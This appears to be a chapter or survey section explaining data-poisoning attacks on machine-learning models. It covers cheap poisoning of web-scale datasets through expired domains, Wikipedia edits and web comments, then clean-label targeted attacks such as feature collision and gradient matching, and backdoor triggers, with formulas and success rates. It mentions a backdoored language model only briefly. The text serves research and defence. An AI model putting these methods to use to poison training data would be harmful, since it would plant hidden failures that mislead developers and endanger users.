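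"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images, by spending $60 on expired domains that hosted the images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The paper first appeared in February 2023, and the estimate in its revised version uses domain prices from July of that year. Older collections were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and even on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

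The attack works only if people still download the pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which serve as the labels. To test whether this protects the model, Carlini and colleagues looked for purchasable pictures whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the collection) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the intended label 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time. The $60 budget would therefore cover far more pictures than these attacks needed, although an attacker who needs particular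 captions has fewer cheap domains to choose from.

Carlini and colleagues searched two collections for signs that anyone had done this and found none. They also proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that users can discard any picture that doesn't match. Six collections have adopted this remedy. However, it also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

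An attacker can also poison Wikipedia data by editing articles just before they are copied into one of the encyclopedia's periodic snapshots. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on the snapshots, and a bad edit that gets into one stays there. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. Bans and limits on the rate of editing, which these estimates ignore, would stop anyone from reaching those figures, but poisoning only a few hundred articles would be much easier.

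### Comments on web pages

Wikipedia makes up a very small part of the text used to train language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the rest by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most such training text. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the usual processing. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those also survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives

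$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or about one page in 750.

Graf and colleagues assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, a figure they take from Souly and colleagues. At the overall success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get that many through. If they skipped pages without comment sections, they would need only about 6,300, since roughly 4% of posted poisoned comments get through. Both numbers are probably too low, because the calculation treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, while in practice moderators would delete some of the comments and some sites require an account. Advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning the data because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

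### Two attacks on the same data

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares different attacks in one experiment, which makes it easier to see how the attacker's aim affects the test score. Khan and Abusaqer drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures each from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They used three simple classifiers. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, and the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

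They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures (400, 800 or 1,600) and left the test set clean. In the label-flipping attack, they gave randomly chosen pictures a random wrong label. In the backdoor attack, they put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of pictures from classes other than 0 and relabelled them as class 0. To measure how well the backdoor worked, they added the square to test pictures from those classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

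All results below are percentages, and each group of three is for budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 / 85.90 / 83.00 | 90.10 / 89.80 / 89.80 | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 / 80.45 / 79.05 | 83.30 / 84.15 / 82.85 | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56 |
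| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 / 94.40 / 94.00 | 94.80 / 94.45 / 94.25 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 / 79.75 / 77.95 | 82.30 / 82.50 / 82.00 | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 / 70.05 / 70.65 | 76.15 / 76.40 / 73.35 | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 / 83.95 / 84.35 | 84.55 / 83.85 / 84.45 | 99.22 / 100 / 100 |

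For logistic regression on MNIST, flipping 20% of the labels cut accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%, or 141 more mistakes on the 2,000 test pictures. The backdoor, which also poisoned 20% of the training data, left accuracy at 89.80%, only five more mistakes than the clean model, but the model misclassified 98.84% of the pictures with the square as zeros.

The contrast is weaker in some cases. The random forests lost at most 0.75 points with flipped labels, and the SVM lost 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST with the largest backdoor. A skilled attacker could also do more damage by flipping labels than these results show. Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that well-chosen flips can be much more harmful than random ones.

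The small test set limits what we can conclude about the backdoor's effect on accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 2,000 pictures is about 0.67 points, so we can't distinguish a drop of 0.25 points from no drop. Three of the 18 backdoored models scored slightly higher than their clean counterparts, presumably by chance. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The attack success rates are much more certain, because they are so high and each was measured on about 1,800 pictures.

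The more serious limitation is the size of the poisoning budgets. The lowest, 5%, is 500 times the share that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M. The backdoor already worked almost perfectly at 5%, so the experiment can't show how few poisoned pictures would have been enough. A quick look at the data would also have exposed these pictures. MNIST has about 790 zeros per 8,000 pictures, so even at the lowest budget, a third of the training pictures labelled "0" were other digits with a white square in the corner.

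## Changing the prediction for one chosen input

An attacker who wants to change the prediction for a single input can be far less conspicuous than in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment. Every poisoned example can have a correct label, and sometimes one poisoned example is enough. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants the system to classify one particular bag as safe and can alter a small part of the training set, but a person checks all of it. The trained system does well on its validation data and seems to work, but it classifies that bag as safe.

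### Inserting the target with a wrong label

The crude attack is to add a picture of the bag, labelled "safe", to the training set and let the model memorise it.

This fails if anyone checks the labels. A reviewer who sees a weapon in the picture will correct the label or remove the picture. Correcting the label leaves the attacker worse off than before, because the model then learns the right answer for the input they wanted it to get wrong.

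The attacker therefore needs a clean-label attack. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, but can send their own emails to people whose mail is used to train the filter.

### A problem with two levels

As before, $x_t$ is the target and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. Let $D_c$ be the clean training examples and $X_p$ the poisoned ones, and write $f_\theta$ for the classifier with parameters $\theta$. The attacker wants to solve

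$$\min_{X_p}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(X_p)}(x_t),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(X_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup X_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

while keeping each poisoned picture close to an ordinary one. The right-hand side is normal training, which the developers carry out. The left-hand side is the attacker's choice of pixels. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because one minimisation contains the solution of another.

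The pixels affect the attacker's loss only through the parameters that training produces, so the attacker has to train a network to test each set of poisoned pictures. To work out how to change each pixel, they would need to differentiate through the whole training run, which *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts at about 100,000 steps in its setting. Researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as logistic regression, but for deep networks the calculation is too big. An exact solution might not help much anyway, because the attacker doesn't know the random starting values or the order of the training examples, and pictures that are perfect for one run may have no effect in another. Practical attacks on deep networks therefore solve an easier problem.

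Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced retraining with a formula. Suppose the attacker changes the pixels of one training picture by a small amount $\delta$. If $\ell_z$ is the loss on that picture and $\ell_t$ the loss on the target, then retraining changes $\ell_t$ by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_t\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell_z\big]\,\delta$$

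where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Reading from right to left, the bracket gives the change in the picture's pull on the parameters, $H^{-1}$ turns that into the change in the parameters after retraining, and $\nabla_\theta\ell_t$ turns the new parameters into a new loss on the target. The attacker computes the direction in which $\delta$ raises the target's loss fastest and moves the pixels that way.

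Koh and Liang tried this on a network that separates dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. Altering one training picture changed the prediction for 57% of 591 targets, altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one. The formula assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss doesn't have this shape. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes the method as limited to shallow models because of the computation it requires.

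### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues found a simpler method for the same kind of transfer learning, with frozen features and a new last layer. Say the target is a picture of a fish and the attacker wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker picks an ordinary picture of a dog, the base image $b$, and looks for a picture $p$ that resembles the dog in its pixels and the fish in its features. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of $x$, this is

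$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term is small when the features of $x$ are close to those of the target, and the second is small when $x$ still looks like the base image. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the second term matters. The search starts at $b$ and alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features nearer to the target's and moving the pixels part of the way back to the base image. The attacker then puts $p$ where the developers will collect it, and whoever labels it calls it a dog.

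A last layer for two classes computes a score $w\cdot\phi(x)+c$ and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat in feature space. On a clean model, $p$ lies on the fish side, because its features are those of a fish. Once it is in the training set with the label "dog", it causes a large loss, and training turns the boundary until $p$ is on the dog side. The target lies almost at the same spot. It isn't in the training set, so its own label does nothing to hold it on the fish side. The two scores can differ only slightly:

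$$\big|\,w\cdot\phi(p)-w\cdot\phi(x_t)\,\big|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|\phi(p)-\phi(x_t)\|$$

If training raises the score of $p$ above zero by more than the right-hand side, the model must also classify the target as a dog. Shafahi and colleagues normally stopped the search when the distance between the features fell below 3, the smallest distance they had found between any two training pictures.

### Dogs and fish

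"Poison Frogs" tested the attack on ImageNet pictures, with a training set of 900 dogs and 900 fish and a test set of 698 dogs and 401 fish. Each of the 1,099 test pictures was the target once. Each run added a single poisoned picture to the training set and retrained the last layer from random values. Every attack succeeded, which the paper compares with the 57% success rate that Koh and Liang reported for one altered picture on the same task. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%.

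Accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. With 1,099 test pictures, 0.2 points is about two pictures. One of them is the target, which came from the test set, so the attack caused only about one other error. The standard error of a 99.5% score on this many pictures is about 0.21 points, so even developers who happened to have the target in their test set would see an average drop no larger than ordinary sampling noise. In a real attack, the test set would usually not contain the target, and the drop would be about half as big.

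The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy fell only slightly. The features have 2,048 dimensions, and a boundary in that space can evidently turn in many ways without crossing many ordinary pictures.

The perfect success rate depends on the size of the training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could give every training picture its assigned label, however odd. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning. Adding a third class didn't help the defender, because it also added weights. With 900 cats in the training set as well, all 100 attacks they tried succeeded, and the model still classified 96.4% of clean test pictures correctly.

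### Training every layer

If the developers train all the layers, the features can change. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained all of it for another ten passes through the data, which included one poisoned frog image made to change the prediction for an airplane image. The two images began with nearly the same features. After training, the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the boundary had hardly moved.

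The frog had features like an airplane's only because the attacker had found and exploited small flaws in the early layers. If those layers are frozen, the flaws remain and the last layer has to adapt to them. Training that can also adjust the early layers repairs the flaws instead, since this makes the network classify the frog correctly.

To stop the repair, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, using 30% target and 70% base, before searching for the poisoned picture. The poisoned pictures then share visual content with the target, which makes them harder to separate from it. The researchers also used about 50 poisoned pictures made from different base images, 0.1% of the training set. To classify all of these correctly without moving the target, the network would have to learn features that distinguish the target from every one of them. In practice,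 it often moved the target in among the base class, while the boundary stayed where it was.

About 60% of attacks on bird images succeeded when they used 50 poisoned dog images. This figure comes from 30 trials, so its standard error is about nine percentage points. Poisoned frog images worked against 53% of randomly chosen airplane images and 70% of the 50 airplane images that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence.

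Cinà and colleagues write in their survey that feature collision fails once the feature extractor changes. This is true for one poisoned picture, but not always for 50 blended ones. It is nearly true for a network trained from scratch, which doesn't yet have the features the attacker used. Huang and colleagues tried feature collision against such networks and never succeeded at any budget.

### Attacks on networks trained from scratch

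*MetaPoison* returns to the problem with two levels and shortens the inner one. The attacker takes a partly trained network with parameters $\theta_0$, runs two training steps on data that include the poisoned pictures, and checks what those steps did to the target:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,X_p)$$

$$X_p\;\leftarrow\;X_p-\eta\,\nabla_{X_p}\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),\,y^*\big)$$

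Here $L$ is the training loss, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes. Differentiating through two steps is computationally feasible. The hope is that pictures that nudge the network towards the wrong answer over two steps will do so repeatedly over a full run.

Poisoned pictures made with a single network worked only on that network. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each one from new random values when its training ended. Making 500 poisoned pictures took about six hours on one graphics processor. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40 to 90% of the time, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes.

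The attacker doesn't need to get every poisoned picture into the training set. Huang and colleagues found that 500 pictures chosen at random from 5,000 poisoned ones worked better than 500 made together as a set. This would suit an attacker who puts pictures on the web without knowing which ones the developers will download.

Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, is cheaper and starts from the crude attack. A mislabelled copy of the target would work because each training step would lower the loss on the pair $(x_t,y^*)$. The attacker can't insert that copy, but can try to make $P$ correctly labelled pictures have the same effect on the parameters:

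$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),y^*\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

The left side is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce. The right side is the average gradient of the poisoned pictures, each of which is an ordinary picture $x_i$ with a small change $\delta_i$ and its correct label $y_i$. Gradients vary enormously in length during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their directions. They take one trained clean network, hold its parameters fixed, and adjust the pixels to reduce

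$$1-\cos\big(g_t,\,g_p\big)$$

where $g_t$ and $g_p$ are the two gradients. In contrast to feature collision, this involves the parameters of every layer.

They prove that if the angle between the training gradient and $g_t$ stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin, and the steps are small enough, then ordinary training also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The weakness is that the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, while the network passes through many others during training. The alignment does seem to carry over to those. When they trained a poisoned network from scratch, the average alignment stayed positive throughout. In a clean network it turned negative after the first phase, so normal training worked against the attacker.

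Developers often crop, shift and mirror their training pictures at random, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, this cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while making the poisoned pictures raised it back to 91%. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, a standard network, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, MetaPoison in 42.5% and feature collision in 1.25%. These averages come from only ten targets, each with eight networks.

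The attack also worked on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the attacker's label 80% of the time when 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Making the poisoned pictures took less than four hours of GPU time, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

The attack takes all its poisoned pictures from the class whose label the attacker wants, so a small share of the dataset can be a large share of that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Huang and colleagues note that a single class makes up only 0.1% of the data. An attacker with a 0.05% budget therefore alters about half the pictures in the class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 1% budget is enough to alter a tenth of the class.

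Both groups also tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded pictures without revealing what kind of network it uses. Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10 and succeeded more than 15% of the time. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, with a looser limit of 32 on the pixel changes, and the model ranked the attacker's label first in one run out of five.

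### Validation accuracy during training

Huang and colleagues also examined what developers would see during such an attack. With one bird as the target, they trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned, changing only the random seed within each group. All three groups fitted the training data equally fast. Their validation accuracy levelled off at about 80%, and the three sets of curves coincided.

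The loss on the target bird differed clearly between the groups. At the end of training, none of the clean networks classified the bird as a dog, while nearly all those trained with 5% poisoned data did, as did some of those with 0.5%. Only the attacker could have plotted this last set of curves, because no one else knew which bird was the target.

The comparison covers one target, and Huang and colleagues judged the curves by eye. With 72 networks in each group, a statistical test might have found a small difference in average accuracy. But developers normally train only one network or a few, and have no group trained on clean data for comparison. A large enough attack does lower accuracy noticeably, as happened in other runs with a 10% budget.

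### The attacks on equal terms

The attacks' inventors reported the success rates given so far, and each chose their own networks, budgets and limits on visible changes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) repeated several of the original tests and then changed one condition at a time. The table gives its results for feature collision and for a later attack called convex polytope.

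| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Developers use a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% (already in use) |
| No pixel value changes by more than 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Frozen features come from a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Attacker doesn't know the type of network | 4% | 16% |
| Target picture is mirrored | 7% | 40% |

The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned pictures $p_1,\dots,p_J$ whose features surround the target's, so that $\phi(x_t)$ is approximately a weighted average $\sum_j c_j\phi(p_j)$, with nonnegative weights $c_j$ that add up to 1. A linear last layer then gives the target a score close to the same weighted average of the poisoned pictures' scores. If the layer classifies all the poisoned pictures as dogs by a wide margin, it must classify the target as a dog too. This needs less precision than making one picture's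 features match the target's.

Some of the original feature-collision pictures weren't clean-label. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that the attack had made unrecognisable. When they limited the pixel changes to keep the pictures natural, the attack lost most of its success.

The results for mirrored targets confirm that poisoned pictures designed for one photograph often fail on a slightly different one. So even if a test set contained a mirror image of the target, the model would usually get it right.

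Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a shared benchmark with random targets, a pixel limit of 8 and the same budget for every attack. The attacker may poison 25 of 2,500 pictures for transfer learning on CIFAR-10, 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch, and 250 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The benchmark also includes bullseye polytope, a much faster variant of convex polytope. All figures are success rates in percent.

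| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, known network | TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
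| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

Most of these rates come from 100 trials per network. The TinyImageNet results for networks trained from scratch come from 25, so the gap there between 44% and 32% could easily be due to chance. In transfer learning, attacks succeed far more often when the attacker knows the network. When the attacker doesn't know it, no attack in the table succeeds more than 10.5% of the time.

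Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that posed a serious threat to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its 26% success rate is an average over three types of network, only one of which the attacker had used to make the poisoned pictures. Geiping and colleagues report similar figures on the same benchmark, with 45% on the type the attacker used and 8% on the least similar one. When they made the pictures with six networks, two of each type, the average rose to about 41%. Not knowing the network is therefore less of an obstacle for an attacker who can guess the likely candidates.

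Even these budgets may be larger than a real attacker could achieve. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14. Someone who controlled a tenth of the pictures in one ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the whole dataset, a fifth of the smallest ImageNet budget mentioned above. Newer attacks haven't replaced the older ones in research, and in October 2026 Han and colleagues still used feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as their standard attacks on single inputs.

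### Which inputs are easy to attack

Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues took the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine wrong labels, with a 1% budget. They trained eight networks for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94% (the 79% mentioned earlier), but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded all eight times, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

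The average is well above the benchmark's 26%, partly because Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. Their attacker also replaces clean pictures instead of adding new ones, which they acknowledge is easier.

They expected that a picture which networks find easy to classify would be hard to attack. To measure this, they train $M$ clean networks for $N$ passes through the data and record after every pass whether each network gets the picture right:

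$$\mathrm{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

EPA stands for "ergodic prediction accuracy". The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 passes, which gave 4,000 predictions for each picture. A picture that networks learn early and never get wrong again scores close to 1. Developers who don't know the right label can instead use the share of predictions that went to the most common label.

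Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Among three cars, the success rate also rose as the score fell. It was 22% for the car with a score of 0.9988, 90% for the one with 0.6775, and almost 99% for the one with 0.0275.

Clean networks hardly ever classify that last car correctly. If it were in the test set, a successful attack would replace one wrong answer with another, and the test score wouldn't change. Such errors also make the success rates for low-scoring pictures harder to interpret. Across all ten classes, Xu and colleagues looked at 9,000 pairings of a picture with a wrong label, and in 1,135 of them the clean model already gave the attacker's label. They left these out when comparing labels. If the 93.83% includes such pairings, it overstates what the poisoning achieved.

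Judging how vulnerable an input is to attack requires following the network's predictions through training, not just checking its final confidence. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images that clean networks classified with over 99% confidence by the end of training. The attack succeeded on 47% of the group with higher EPA and 91% of the group with lower EPA.

Two further measures take the attacker's label into account. For the poisoning distance, the defender starts with clean parameters $\theta_c$, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and finds the shortest single step that changes the answer:

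$$\min\{\eta>0:\;f_{\theta_c-\eta g}(x_t)=y^*\}$$

A short step means the clean model is already close to one that makes the desired mistake. The other measure takes the parameters at the end of that step and computes a lower bound on the share of poisoned data that any attacker would need to reach them. This doesn't guarantee that the target is safe, because the bound covers only those parameters and an attacker may find others that work. Such guarantees need different training methods. The choice of wrong label affects the attack's success rate, which for airplanes averaged 57% with the hardest label and 74% with the easiest. Both measures usually ranked the easiest and hardest labels correctly, though not for every class.

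EPA best distinguished hard targets from easy ones when the attacker's budget was small. Against dogs, a 1% budget gave success rates of 96% on high-scoring pictures and 99% on low-scoring ones, while a 0.1% budget gave 26% and 66%. In another test on high-scoring pictures, which are the harder targets, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success only from 64% to 73%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers use these measures to find their most vulnerable inputs and check them by hand. The measures separate the most and least vulnerable inputs well but are poor at predicting individual cases. Over 200 random airplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where in one comparison attacks succeeded on 66% of the high-scoring pictures and 25% of the low-scoring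 ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class were too few for the networks to learn stably. Another limitation is that developers can score only the inputs they already have, which may not include the attacker's target.

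## Changing predictions whenever a trigger is present

Poisoned pictures designed to change a model's prediction for one photograph often fail on a mirrored copy of it. A backdoor doesn't have this limitation, because the attacker can add the trigger to any input, including inputs that didn't exist when they poisoned the data.

### How training creates a backdoor

In the simplest version, the attacker takes ordinary examples from several classes, adds the same trigger to all of them and labels them all $y^*$. The trigger is the one thing these examples have in common, and it predicts their label perfectly. A parameter change that makes the network respond to the trigger therefore lowers the loss on all of them at once, whereas the network would have to memorise them one by one. Training on clean examples does little to reverse this change, because they don't contain the trigger and so don't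 activate the response to it.

The backdoor stays inactive on the test set too, unless poisoned examples have got into that set. This is why most of the backdoors in Khan and Abusaqer's comparison barely changed the test score.

Describing a backdoor takes at least three measurements. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attack success rate is how often the backdoor works on test inputs with the trigger added. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model ignores a pattern that resembles the trigger but isn't the same. Souly and colleagues use all three. One of their fine-tuned language models scored 100% on clean accuracy, 96% on attack success and 93% on near-trigger accuracy, so about 7% of the inputs with a similar pattern also set off the backdoor.

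The attacker wants all three numbers to be high. If near-trigger accuracy is low, users may set off the backdoor by accident, and a defender can find it with a rough guess at the trigger. Developers who don't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

### A dishonest contractor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who specifies a network's design but has a contractor train it. The user accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some minimum on held-out data that the contractor has never seen. The contractor may train in any way they like. Gu and colleagues mainly added poisoned examples to the training set, though they sometimes also had to change the step size or batch size to make the training error converge.

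"BadNets" first tested handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. This corner is always dark in the original pictures, so no ordinary test picture contains the trigger. The paper trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. A network trained only on clean pictures had an error rate of 0.5%. The backdoored networks' error rates on clean pictures ranged from 0.05 percentage points lower to 0.17 points higher, which at worst is 17 more mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures. On pictures with the trigger, every network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

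In another version, the trigger made the network output the next digit up, so a 3 became a 4. The network still had to recognise the digit to give the wrong answer. It made slightly fewer errors on clean pictures than a network trained without poisoned data (0.48% against 0.50%), and it gave the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of pictures with the trigger.

Gu and colleagues used a street-sign dataset of 8,612 pictures in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. It was meant to make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

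| Measurement | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy, clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Accuracy, all clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | not tested | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

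Gu and colleagues conclude from the overall averages that these networks would pass validation. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three networks, by 12 points in the one with the bomb trigger. A user who measured accuracy separately for each class and knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop.

In the BadNets paper, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A network trained on poisoned data classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

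The backdoor partly survived retraining for a new task. A user who downloads the American network might retrain its last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues did this with a network whose trigger caused random wrong answers. The retrained network's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from one without a backdoor, so a test on clean signs would have favoured the backdoored network. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

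### An attacker who can only add data

The contractor in these experiments controls the entire training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, such as one dishonest member of a data collection team. This attacker can insert a few labelled examples but can't see the rest of the training set and doesn't know what kind of network the developers will use.

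The attacked system recognises faces, and the attacker wants to be mistaken for someone with access to a building. About 50 poisoned examples in a training set of some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. The trigger could be a physical object, such as a certain pair of reading glasses. Different people wearing those glasses could set off the backdoor from different angles. A different pair didn't set it off, and near-trigger accuracy measures this property.

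Five poisoned examples were enough for a narrower attack, in which only inputs similar to one picture trigger the backdoor. This is close to changing a single prediction, except that the attacker can supply the wrong label along with the picture.

### Room for an exception

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains why one network can learn both the task and the exception, using an argument that applies to classifiers in general. The linear case is simple enough to work through in two dimensions.

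Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each sign. The first, $s$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the sign looks like a speed-limit sign. The second, $t$, is 1 if there is a yellow note on the sign and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is "speed limit" when $s>0$ and "stop" when $s<0$. The classifier computes

$$w_1 s+w_2 t$$

and answers "speed limit" if the result is positive. Ordinary signs have no notes, so $t=0$ and the score is just $w_1s$. Any positive $w_1$ gives perfect accuracy, and $w_2$ can be anything at all. Ordinary data lie along a line in the plane and leave the other direction unused.

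The attacker now inserts stop signs that have notes on them and labels them "speed limit". The classifier fits these poisoned examples if $w_1s+w_2>0$ for every one. The weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$ achieve this, because $s+2$ is at least 1 for every sign. On ordinary signs the score is still $s$. The classifier therefore misreads every stop sign with a note but makes no mistakes on clean data, so the affected share is exactly zero.

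The same example shows how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. Say there are $m$ of them, and the lowest value of $s$ among them is $s_{\min}$. Any classifier that fits the whole training set has $w_1>0$ and $w_1s_{\min}+w_2>0$, so it must also misread every new stop sign with a note whose $s$ is above $s_{\min}$. If the new sign comes from the same distribution as the poisoned ones, the chance that it has the lowest $s$ of all $m+1$ signs is $1/(m+1)$. The expected attack success rate is therefore at least

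$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

which is 98% for 50 poisoned examples. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula. A million more signs without notes would put no further constraint on $w_2$.

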